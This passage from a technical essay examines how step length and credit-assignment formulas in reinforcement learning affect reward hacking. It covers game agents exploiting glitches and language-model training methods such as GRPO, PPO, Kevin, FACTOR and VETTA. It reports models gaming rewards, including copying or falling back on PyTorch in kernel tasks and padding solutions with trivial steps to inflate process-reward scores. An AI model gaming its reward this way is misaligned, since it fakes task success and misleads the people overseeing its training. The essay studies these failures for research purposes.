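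A cleaner comparison would adjust the discount factor γ for step length, give every agent the same amount of game time and repeat the training several times. The reported confidence intervals measure only the variation across the 100 evaluation games, not the variation between training runs.

### Is a dull way of winning a reward hack?

In these experiments, the agent gained points for causing damage, lost points for suffering it, and received a final bonus for winning or penalty for losing. *FightLadder* (2024), which introduced the software used in the experiments, describes the single-player task as competing against the game's built-in opponent. An agent that wins every game by repeating one move has done what the designers asked, so it is not reward hacking if winning is the true reward.

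It could count as hacking if the designers wanted a player who could beat anyone. Wins against the training opponent would then be the proxy, and wins against other opponents would be closer to the true reward. But the table doesn't show a steady trade-off between the two. The agent that could choose a frame-skip of up to 32 won every game against the training opponent and did better against unseen opponents than any agent with a fixed frame-skip.

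"Overfitting" is probably a better description than "reward hacking", because the agents learned the weaknesses of one opponent and little else. The paper calls the strategies "arguably uninteresting" and recommends stronger opponents for future tests. It also suggests using agents with very long frame-skips as an easy way to check an opponent for weaknesses. This advice is sensible even if the strategies aren't reward hacks, because a scripted opponent that loses to one repeated move is a poor measure of skill.

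### An exploit must be possible, and the agent must find it

The two results are compatible if step length affects both which exploits the agent's available actions can produce and which ones the agent is likely to come across and learn to repeat during training. Finer control makes more exploits possible, and longer steps can make some of them easier to discover. This distinction is an inference. Neither study makes it, and no experiment here has tested it directly.

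Suppose a glitch in a Sonic level gives the agent points if it holds one particular combination of buttons for exactly 12 frames. An untrained agent picks at random among eight combinations at every decision. The table shows how often it would trigger the glitch.

| Frame-skip | Decisions needed for the hold | How often random play triggers the glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | About once in 47 years |
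| 2 | 6 | About once in 3 hours |
| 4 | 3 | About 81 times an hour |
| 5 | Impossible | Never |
| 12 | 1 | About 1,700 times an hour |
| 15 | Impossible | Never |

Lengthening the agent's steps makes this exploit more likely up to a point, then makes it impossible. An agent that decides on every frame can perform the exploit but is very unlikely to find it by random play. At a frame-skip of 12 the agent finds it almost at once, and at 15 it can't perform it at all.

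Other exploits would depend on step size differently. If Sonic had to hold the buttons for at least 12 frames, the exploit would also work with frame-skips of 5 and 15, and longer steps would make it easier to find. An exploit that required him to change buttons on every frame would work only with a frame-skip of 1. There is therefore no reason to expect either finer or coarser steps to increase exploitation of every faulty reward.

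The theory of frame-skip also implies that longer steps can't remove an exploit if its advantage over legitimate play is large enough. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proved a limit on the loss from frame-skip. With γ at 0.99 and properly converted, a frame-skip of 4 loses at most about 75 times the price of inertia, which is the most an agent can lose by repeating an action once too often. If an exploit beats the best legitimate play by more than this limit, the best policy at a frame-skip of 4 still scores higher than any legitimate policy, so it must also be an exploit. This guarantee is of little use in a game with pits, where the price of inertia is high.

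Longer steps can also make good behaviour easier to find. In two of the six Atari games that Braylan and colleagues tested, long frame-skips gave the best results at the time. The effect on reward hacking depends on whether longer steps help the exploit more than the intended behaviour. They probably do when the exploit is one repeated action and the intended behaviour requires quick reactions, as in Street Fighter.

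To exploit a faulty reward, an agent must find the exploit and also prefer it to the intended behavior. Changing the step length without converting γ can change that preference too, as in the earlier choice between looping and finishing the level.

### Evidence that discovery matters

Other studies support parts of this account, though none tests how step length affects hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an exploit that the agent could carry out but would have trouble finding. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target. The experimenters added a 50-point bonus for keeping the tip of the arm inside a small region for 15 consecutive steps, which random movements were very unlikely to earn. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently found the exploit once the target happened to fall inside the region during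 an episode, because the intended task then led the arm there.

Longer steps could make this exploit more or less likely. If the arm repeated each action for five steps, it would need to make only three suitable decisions in a row to earn the bonus. But with coarser control, it might overshoot the region.

Some further evidence comes from *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems. It finds that a model's initial tendency to hack isn't enough to predict when hacking will start, because the training method and chance matter too. Using a simulator of the training process, it also finds that hacking starts sooner when the model makes more attempts at each problem. We would expect this if discovery is a bottleneck, since more attempts give the model more chances to find an exploit.

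### Atari loops and a stalled plane

Most reports of exploits in games don't vary the step length, so they can only illustrate the distinction. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes agents that got stuck in loops. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level, so it kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out. The paper also reports very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

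They don't blame step length for any of this, and every agent used a frame-skip of 4. They attribute poor Atari scores in general to weak exploration, a lack of basic human knowledge and reward clipping, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping makes many small rewards worth more than one large one. In Bowling, for example, ten strikes in a row give a single reward of 300 points, which clipping cuts to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. This fault in the reward would exist at any step length.

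Toromanoff and colleagues used "sticky actions", where the game randomly repeated an earlier action a quarter of the time. The agents still learned their loops, so the loops can't have depended on perfect timing. They would probably also work with moderately longer steps.

Pan and colleagues found a different kind of exploit in Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane along a river. They rewarded it for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they earned the survival reward without facing any danger. Pan and colleagues don't report which buttons trigger the bug. Longer steps should make it easier to find if it requires a long press, but impossible if it requires a quick tap. Replaying the same button presses at different frame-skips would show which it requires.

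Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that an agent found a glitch in Q\*bert. A particular sequence of actions completed the first level without moving on to the next. The platforms began to blink and the agent kept gaining points, which raised the best known score for a learning agent from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The glitch was so rare that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about it.

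The agent's training method, an evolution strategy, probably made such a glitch easier to find. The method makes random changes to a whole network and favours those that raise the score. Each changed network plays an entire game in its own consistent way, so its exploration doesn't average out as random button presses do. Short steps may therefore hinder discovery less with such methods, and the advantage of long steps in Street Fighter, where the agents explored by choosing random actions, may not carry over to them.

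### Exploits that depend on timing

Some exploits depend on when the agent acts. Dharna and colleagues recount the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets. An agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Circling mostly repeats the same choice, so fairly long steps should make the behaviour easier to find, but very long steps would make it hard to steer around the lagoon and reach the targets on time.

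In StarCraft II, agents received a reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents learned to stop attacking, let the shields recover and then damage them again. Longer steps should make this trick easier to discover, because it mostly requires waiting, and an agent with longer steps has to choose not to attack fewer times in a row.

Short steps probably make it easier to exploit one faulty reward in Minecraft. An agent called VPT could click on an item in the recipe book and close its inventory before the game had filled the crafting grid. The item then appeared in the inventory and triggered the reward for crafting it, but the agent couldn't use it. VPT makes 20 decisions per second of game time, according to *Interpretability in Action* (2024), so it can close the inventory a twentieth of a second after clicking. An agent that acted once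 a second might close it too late, although the accounts of this exploit don't say how long the opportunity lasts.

Even at 20 decisions per second, only some agents learned this trick. Agents that started from a model trained on all kinds of human play learned it, while those that started from a version trained only on the first few minutes of play, when people nearly always craft basic tools properly, did not. The researchers think the second group had already learned enough about proper crafting to avoid the exploit. Both groups could perform it, so the difference must come from what they were likely to try and what they valued.

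### The simulator's own time step

A simulator also works in steps, usually much shorter than the agent's. Lehman and colleagues describe virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved to swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which moves each body part as if its velocity stayed constant during a simulation step. This approximation causes errors that are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

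A weight on a frictionless spring shows why speed matters. Its energy should stay constant, but the simplest version of the Euler method multiplies it at every simulation step by

$$1 + (2\pi f h)^2,$$

where $f$ is the number of swings per second and $h$ is the length of the simulation step in seconds. With one-millisecond steps, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% more energy each second. One that swings ten times a second ends up with about 50 times as much energy after a single second.

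Longer decision steps could have prevented the twitching. A limb that moves back and forth ten times a second changes direction 20 times a second, so if each change needs its own decision, the agent has to decide at least every 50 milliseconds. This is the clearest example of an exploit that short decision steps make possible.

Longer simulation steps have the opposite effect, because the errors grow with $h$. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from Nick Cheney and colleagues' work on soft robots. To save computing time, the simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers fixed this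 by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, requiring larger bodies and changing how the simulator calculated its step length.

To make an agent decide less often, designers should therefore have it hold each action for longer, without changing the simulation step. Lengthening the simulation step instead may remove exploits like the twitching but create new ones like the vibrating robots.

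The period over which the reward is measured can also matter. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that evolved an electronic circuit to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. Some circuits scored well by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, because these signals were stable enough over the 2 milliseconds that the scoring system sampled. An oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits made no decisions, so the remedy would be a longer or repeated measurement rather than a different step size.

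### Testing whether an exploit needs exact timing

The Sonic benchmark already includes a way to test this. Its rules require a "sticky frame skip", which has a 25% chance of delaying each new action by one frame. Nichol and colleagues introduced it because simple fixed scripts can often beat games that respond identically every time.

The same delay can show how much an exploit depends on timing. In the 12-frame example, the hold has the right length only if the game delays both its beginning and its end, or neither, which happens 62.5% of the time. An exploit that needs ten button changes in a row, each on an exact frame, would work less than 6% of the time. The delay should barely affect a loop like the one in Bank Heist. Longer decision steps may well prevent an exploit that stops working under these delays, but they are more likely to help the next agent find one that keeps working.

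## Tokens, turns and tool calls as units of credit in language-model agents

A language model always picks one token at a time, whereas a game-playing agent's frame-skip sets how often it decides. Researchers can still choose whether the training algorithm treats a token, a tool call or a whole turn as one action when it assigns credit. With some common formulas, that choice also changes which answers the training favours.

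### One episode described in two ways

Suppose a model has to fix a bug and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end. It takes three turns and writes 500 tokens, not counting the text its tools return.

| Turn | Tokens | What the model does | Reward if each token is an action | Reward if each turn is an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–120 | Finds the faulty function | 0 for every token | 0 |
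| 2 | 121–420 | Makes a flawed edit | 0 for every token | 0 |
| 3 | 421–500 | Repairs the edit, and the tests pass | 1 for token 500, 0 for the rest | 1 |

Zhang describes both formulations. At the token level, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token to it. At the turn level, each action is a complete response. The state then includes files, web pages and other things that the model only partly sees, and the result of an action depends on what the tools return.

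The two descriptions agree on how likely a turn is, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$\log \pi(\text{turn}) = \sum_j \log \pi(\text{token}_j).$$

Treating each token as a step gives the same policy gradient as treating each turn as a step, provided nothing is discounted and every token gets its turn's advantage. The gradients differ when the algorithm applies a decay at each step, divides by the number of steps or estimates a separate advantage for each step.

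Whether an action is a token or a turn also matters in PPO, which limits how far one update can change an action's probability, often to 20%. If each of the 300 tokens in turn 2 becomes 0.1% more likely, every token is well within the limit, but the turn as a whole becomes 35% more likely, which exceeds it.

### One advantage for the whole attempt

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't divide credit among tokens, turns or tool calls. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task, divided by the group's standard deviation. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token then gets an advantage of 1.73 in a successful attempt and −0.58 in a failed one.

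In the example, the flawed edit in turn 2 gets the same credit, 1.73, as the repair in turn 3. Flawed edits should turn up more often in failed attempts, so these errors in credit tend to average out over enough attempts. That takes longer when attempts are long. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, all of which would get the same credit.

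Most of those tokens never reach the environment. In the tasks in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, the commands that the environment carries out make up 2.6% to 15.3% of what the model writes, and the rest is reasoning. The paper's method does not change the advantages, but it gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more to command tokens where a reference model's predictions are uncertain. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised success in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 26.2% to 37.5%.

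### Why long wrong answers get off lightly

GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this biases the training. Correct answers get a stronger push per token when they are short, and wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token when they are long.

A little algebra shows how this changes the goal. Let $R$ be an attempt's reward, $b$ the group's average and $L$ the attempt's length. Leaving aside clipping and the standard deviation, and treating $b$ as fixed during an update, GRPO pushes the model to increase the average of

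$$\frac{R-b}{L}$$

instead of the average of $R$. With $b = 0.25$, this gives:

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0075 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong | −0.0025 | −0.00025 |

A model that can't solve a problem gets a higher score under this formula by writing more. Suppose one model is right 30% of the time, and writes 1,000 tokens when it is right and 100 when it is wrong. Another is right only 25% of the time but always writes 1,000 tokens. The formula gives the second model the higher score.

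Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. GRPO's answers kept growing after the improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO's did not, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter. The two methods reached about the same accuracy. Researchers had often taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but part of that growth may have come from GRPO's formula.

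The experiment removed both divisions at once, but only the division by length directly favours long wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds some support, as it found the same bias in a simpler fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when trained on correct and incorrect answers than on correct ones alone. The bias doesn't explain everything, though. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, and the trends it found persisted under Liu and colleagues' correction.

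Liu and colleagues found the same problem in PPO code as in GRPO. All five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In large groups, a question the model solves 5% of the time gets 2.3 times the weight of one it solves half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, objects that questions the model solves about half the time are the most informative. For a single question with a right-or-wrong reward, the division doesn't change which policy is best, but it matters when improving on one question makes the model worse at another.

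Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do more harm when the reward has several parts. Suppose eight answers are all wrong, and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The average and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update is as strong as if half the answers had been correct. *EFRame* (2025) describes this effect, warns that it leads to reward hacking, and uses plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

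### A signal that fades with every token

PPO can give each token its own advantage, with the help of a critic, a network that predicts the return from each position. At every token, the algorithm compares the critic's prediction before and after:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The advantage of token $t$ adds up these changes from that token onwards, with less weight on later ones:

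$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The trace decay $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much the algorithm relies on the critic. A good critic's prediction drops as soon as the model makes a mistake, so the algorithm can use that drop instead of relying only on the final reward. If the critic predicts the same value everywhere, only the final reward is informative, and its weight shrinks with each token further back. At a decay of 0.95 per token, the final reward keeps about 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens back.

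In the bug-fixing episode, the last token of turn 2 comes 80 tokens before the reward and gets 1.7% of it. The last token of turn 1 gets about three billionths. If the same decay were applied once per turn instead of once per token, turn 1 would get 90% of the reward and turn 2 would get 95%.

The effect of the 0.95 depends heavily on whether it is $\gamma$ or $\lambda$. A $\gamma$ of 0.95 per token makes a distant reward worth less, so training should favor writing fewer tokens before the reward. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 with $\gamma$ at 1 does not change the reward's value, and if the critic is accurate, the advantages are correct on average for any $\lambda$.

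Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied what happens when the critic is poor. They trained a model on competition maths, which needs long reasoning, using the common settings $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the problem to two causes. First, the critic started as a copy of a reward model that had learned to score only finished answers, so it gave low scores to unfinished ones. Each added token then looked like progress, and these errors accumulated into inflated advantages for the early tokens, which pushed the model towards short answers. Second, the fading signal kept the critic from learning how early tokens affected the result.

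Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed model. It then sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic but keeps it at 0.95 for the policy, where a lower value reduces noise. The score on AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either change made the results worse. They argue that using two values of $\lambda$ adds no bias. But the policy's advantages still include the critic's predictions for later tokens, so any errors in those predictions also affect the advantages.

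*VAPO* (2025) builds on this work and sets $\lambda$ according to the length of each response, because $\lambda$ compounds over tokens as a discount does. For the first token of a 10,000-token answer to keep the same share of credit that a $\lambda$ of 0.95 leaves after 100 tokens, $\lambda$ has to be about 0.9995. VAPO also makes several other changes, including a different way of averaging the loss over tokens, so its overall results don't show how much adjusting $\lambda$ contributes.

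### Discounting by turn in Kevin

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The model gets four turns per attempt to write a kernel, see whether it works and how fast it runs, and try again. A failed kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

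The credit for a turn is its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns, so a failed kernel that leads to a good one still earns something. Baronio and colleagues tested a $\gamma$ of 0.4 and 0.8 per turn, and also tried taking the largest discounted score instead of the sum. Suppose the model fails, then writes a correct but slow kernel, then a fast one, and then fails again:

| Turn | Score | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Largest, γ = 0.8 |
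|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.11 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum at 0.8, the slow kernel gets more credit than the fast one. The sum at 0.4 gave the best results when the model had eight turns at test time, and Baronio and colleagues chose it for the final model. With fewer turns, using the largest score at 0.8 worked better.

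A $\gamma$ of 0.4 gives the model an effective horizon of less than two turns. Suppose one plan yields four kernels that match PyTorch's speed, each scoring 1.3, and another yields three failures and then a kernel five times as fast as PyTorch, scoring 5.3. Without a discount, the totals are 5.2 and 5.3. With $\gamma$ at 0.4, the discounted returns at the first turn are 2.1 and 0.34, so training strongly favours the safe plan at that turn. The evaluation would favour the risky plan because it counts only the fastest kernel in each attempt.

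On 100 new tasks, the final multi-turn model found a correct kernel for 82%, and its kernels averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed. A version trained on single turns also reached 82%, but its kernels averaged only 0.85 times PyTorch's speed. When both models instead got 128 separate single-turn tries, the single-turn version's kernels were slightly faster, at 0.70 times PyTorch's speed against 0.65. The multi-turn model had practised using feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit of credit.

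A per-turn discount penalises extra turns, as *ProCredit* showed, but not extra reasoning within a turn. With a discount of 0.999 per token, another 100 tokens of reasoning reduce a later reward by about 10%, while an extra turn adds no penalty of its own. A model that responds to these incentives would do more in each turn under a per-turn discount, much as the fighting-game agent had reason to choose longer actions, and would write less under a per-token discount.

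### Reward hacking in Kevin

In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues often saw the model cheat by copying the PyTorch version it was supposed to replace, inheriting from it, or writing a broken kernel with code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. The stronger model cheated more subtly. When asked to merge several operations into one kernel, it merged the easy ones and left the slow convolution in PyTorch. The researchers responded by giving no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

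They blame advantage normalisation for part of the problem. When a model can't write a correct kernel, hacks may be the only answers that get any reward. If one answer in a group of 16 gets a reward and the rest get zero, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about 3.9, however small the reward was. Without the division, a hack that copies the PyTorch code would get an advantage of about 1.2, so training would still reinforce it, but less strongly.

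This hacking also appeared in single-turn training, so the discount can't be its only cause. Baronio and colleagues don't compare hacking rates across discounts.

After long training, the model also became unstable and began to produce repetitive nonsense, first in the final turn of an attempt and then in earlier ones. Dividing the loss by a constant instead of the response length, together with tighter limits on the size of each update, held this off until step 100. The experiment combined the two changes, so either could be responsible.

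### Comparing actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which keeps GRPO's comparison between whole attempts and adds one between individual turns. It looks for moments when several attempts reached the same state, such as the same page of a shopping site, and compares what happened after each action taken there. *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO in some of its experiments, writes the combined advantage as

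$$A = A^E + \omega A^S,$$

where $A^E$ compares attempts, $A^S$ compares actions from the same state and $\omega$ sets the weight of the second part.

Most tests of these methods use the same few benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and ScienceWorld (text-based science tasks). With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded on 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 75.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. This version of GiGPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The version that does scored 90.8% and 72.8%, so normalisation mattered much less here than the added comparison.

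GiGPO does not always outperform GRPO. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Sokoban. When the only task reward was for solving the puzzle, GiGPO reached 63.8% and GRPO 28.7%. When smaller rewards were added along the way, GiGPO fell to 47.7% and GRPO rose to 60.9%.

States that look the same can also differ in ways hidden from the model. Zhang proves that a record of the text, actions and rewards is not always enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. To avoid this problem, researchers can restore a saved copy of the environment and rerun it.

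### Credit for each command in FACTOR

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduced FACTOR, which restores saved states to rerun the rest of a task four times from each of up to two points in an attempt. FACTOR then trains a critic on the results. Each action's credit is the change in the critic's prediction.

In the bug-fixing episode, suppose the chance of success is 25% at the start, 60% after the model finds the faulty function and 50% after the flawed edit. The three credits are

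$$0.60-0.25=0.35,\qquad 0.50-0.60=-0.10,\qquad 1-0.50=0.50.$$

They add up to 0.75, which equals the attempt's reward minus the average. The flawed edit now gets negative credit even though the attempt succeeded.

The unit here is closer to a tool call than a turn, because these credits go only to the command's tokens. The reasoning before the command still gets a single advantage for the whole attempt. Early in training, FACTOR also spreads each credit unevenly over the command's tokens, based on which ones become more likely when a copy of the model is given the environment's reply.

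Ma and colleagues compared FACTOR with GRPO and with SERL, an earlier method that reweights tokens similarly but gives every action the same advantage. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
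| FACTOR with equal credit for every action | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR with credits shuffled between actions | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| FACTOR with equal credit for every token in a command | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

The version of FACTOR that gives every action equal credit is one of the better tests of credit assignment in this literature, because it changes only how the total credit is divided between actions. The total, the reruns and the treatment of tokens stay the same. Performance dropped by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Shuffling the credits is a stricter test because it also keeps their sizes the same. Shuffling lowered performance by 4 points on ScienceWorld but didn't lower it on WebShop, so FACTOR's gain on WebShop probably didn't come from crediting the right actions.

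Small differences in these results may be noise, since two of the SERL baselines appear from their descriptions to have the same set-up but score 0.4 to 0.8 points apart. FACTOR needs 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, though it still outperformed SERL when SERL had the same computing time.

FACTOR also changes how the loss is averaged. Averaging over all tokens gives a long command more weight than a short one with the same credit, so Ma and colleagues average within each command first. This is the same division by length that Liu and colleagues removed from GRPO, applied to a smaller unit. Commands with the same credit then contribute equally to the value of the loss, but the update to a whole command's probability is weighted by its credit divided by its length. A long bad command is therefore penalised less than an equally bad short one, just as a long wrong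 answer is under GRPO. The change still raised success by 1.3 to 3.8 points for both SERL and FACTOR, perhaps because the commands are short enough that the bias has little effect.

### Turns and tokens together in VETTA

VETTA, from October 2026, trains one critic to predict values for both turns and tokens. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for a response, and the token advantages decide how it varies within the response. To keep the two apart, Chen and colleagues subtract the response's average token advantage before adding the token part:

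$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \overline{A}^{\text{token}}_k\right).$$

Here $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token's position in it and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the token part. The method uses $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ for tokens and 0.95 for turns, so rewards are not discounted within or between responses at token level, but at turn level they lose 5% of their value for each turn of delay.

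With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, 76.0% on WebShop and 52.2% on ScienceWorld. These scores can't be compared directly with FACTOR's because the two papers used different test sets. VETTA sets $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, and the choice strongly affects success rates. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 lifted success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%.

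In a further test on WebShop, Chen and colleagues changed which advantage the 1.5-billion-parameter model received.

| Advantage used to train the model | Critic learns turn and token values | Critic learns only the value in use |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Turn plus token, not centred | 55.0% | not tested |
| Turn plus token, centred | 72.8% | not tested |

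The last two rows isolate the effect of subtracting the average, a gain of 17.8 points. The first two rows don't settle which unit is better, because tokens do better when the critic learns both values and turns do better when it learns only one. The switch from tokens to turns also changes $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the unit from that of the decay. Each figure comes from one trained model and one round of sampling.

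Chen and colleagues also compared two forms of PPO that each use a single unit of credit. Turn-level PPO reached 78.1% on Sokoban, with a reward only for solving the puzzle, and 50.7% on ScienceWorld, compared with 35.4% and 40.6% for token-level PPO. On WebShop, with the smaller model, token-level PPO was slightly better. The turn-level version also applies PPO's limit to the probability of the whole response, so the unit of credit is again not the only difference.

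The baseline's name can also be misleading. The PPO scores that Chen and colleagues quote from the GiGPO paper come from a variant that copies the final reward to the end of every response and computes advantages within each response separately. In the bug-fixing episode, tokens 120, 420 and 500 would each get a reward of 1. None of these papers reports a clean test of the unit of credit, which would give both versions the same critic, rewards and limit on updates, and set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1.

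### Better estimates or a different goal?

Some of these methods only estimate more accurately how each choice affects the expected reward. Others change what training rewards by discounting, dividing by length or applying a weight that depends on how the response turned out. Most do both to some degree.

| Method | Changes to the estimate of credit | Changes that can alter the goal |
|---|---|---|
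| GRPO | One advantage for the whole attempt | Divides by length and by the spread of rewards |
| Dr. GRPO | Same as GRPO | Removes both divisions |
| VC-PPO | Trains the critic first and gives it a λ of 1 | None; γ stays at 1 |
| VAPO | Sets λ by response length | Averages the loss over tokens differently |
| Kevin | Credits each turn separately | Discounts by 0.4 per turn and adds up the scores |
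| GiGPO | Compares actions from the same state | Optional division by the spread of rewards |
| FACTOR | Uses changes in predicted success | Averages within each command and reweights its tokens |
| VETTA | Predicts values for turns and tokens | Discounts by 0.95 per turn and centres the token part |

The entry for VETTA's token part follows from a result in Chen and colleagues' appendix. With their token settings and a reward only at the end of each response, the final reward cancels out of the centred part, leaving only differences between the critic's predictions. On average, the centred part therefore works like a small bonus for responses in which the critic predicts success early. If the critic misjudges which openings lead to success, the model could learn to write openings that look promising only to the critic.

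The weights in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* are less of a concern, because each depends only on what comes before its token. If a model could adjust every choice separately, such weights wouldn't change which choice is best. In a real network, the choices share parameters, so the weights can still affect which choices improve at the expense of others.

A method can also change a model's behaviour without changing its goal. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the reward didn't depend on length and $\gamma$ was 1, yet errors in the critic still led the model to write short answers. A shift towards shorter answers or fewer turns could therefore come from either the goal or errors in the critic's estimates. One test is to replace the critic with a more accurate one while keeping the reward and $\gamma$ the same. If the shift disappears, the original critic's errors caused it.

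## Rewards that agents exploit by changing the number of steps

A game-playing agent usually can't change its own frame-skip, but a language model controls where its reasoning steps begin and end. It can start a new step by outputting a blank line or a tag. If the reward depends on the number of steps, the model can increase its reward by changing that number, without doing better work.

Such rewards often come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The formula that designers use to combine those scores into one reward determines whether the agent gains by writing more steps, fewer steps or neither.

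### The same solution in one, five or twenty steps

Suppose a process reward model gives 1 point to a correct step and 0 to a wrong one, plus a final verdict of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a failed one. The table shows five formulas applied to a correct solution and to a failed one with one mistake. The longer versions add true but trivial steps. If the failed solution is written as one step, that step counts as wrong.

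| Formula | Correct, 1 step | Correct, 5 steps | Correct, 20 steps | Failed, 1 step | Failed, 5 steps | Failed, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 1 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Share of correct steps − 0.1 per step | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1.05 |
| Worst step score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
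| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a plain sum, the failed solution in 20 steps gets almost four times the reward of the correct one in five.

The second formula limits this exploit, because padding can never raise a failed solution's reward above 0.4. But if every solution in a group fails, GRPO can still strongly reinforce padding, because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards and so can magnify the small gap between 0.32 and 0.38.

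The third formula resembles algorithms that subtract an average reward at every step. Each extra step then lowers the score, so a correct solution scores highest when the agent produces it in one huge step.

### Adding up the scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They rewarded it for a correct answer and added the sum of the scores for each step in its solution. In one example, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then added steps containing only a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but together they raised the solution's return to 146.42. Models trained with this reward were less accurate than models rewarded only for the final answer.

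To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and either added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a step from the middle. Both changes greatly increased the return.

### PURE and the worst step

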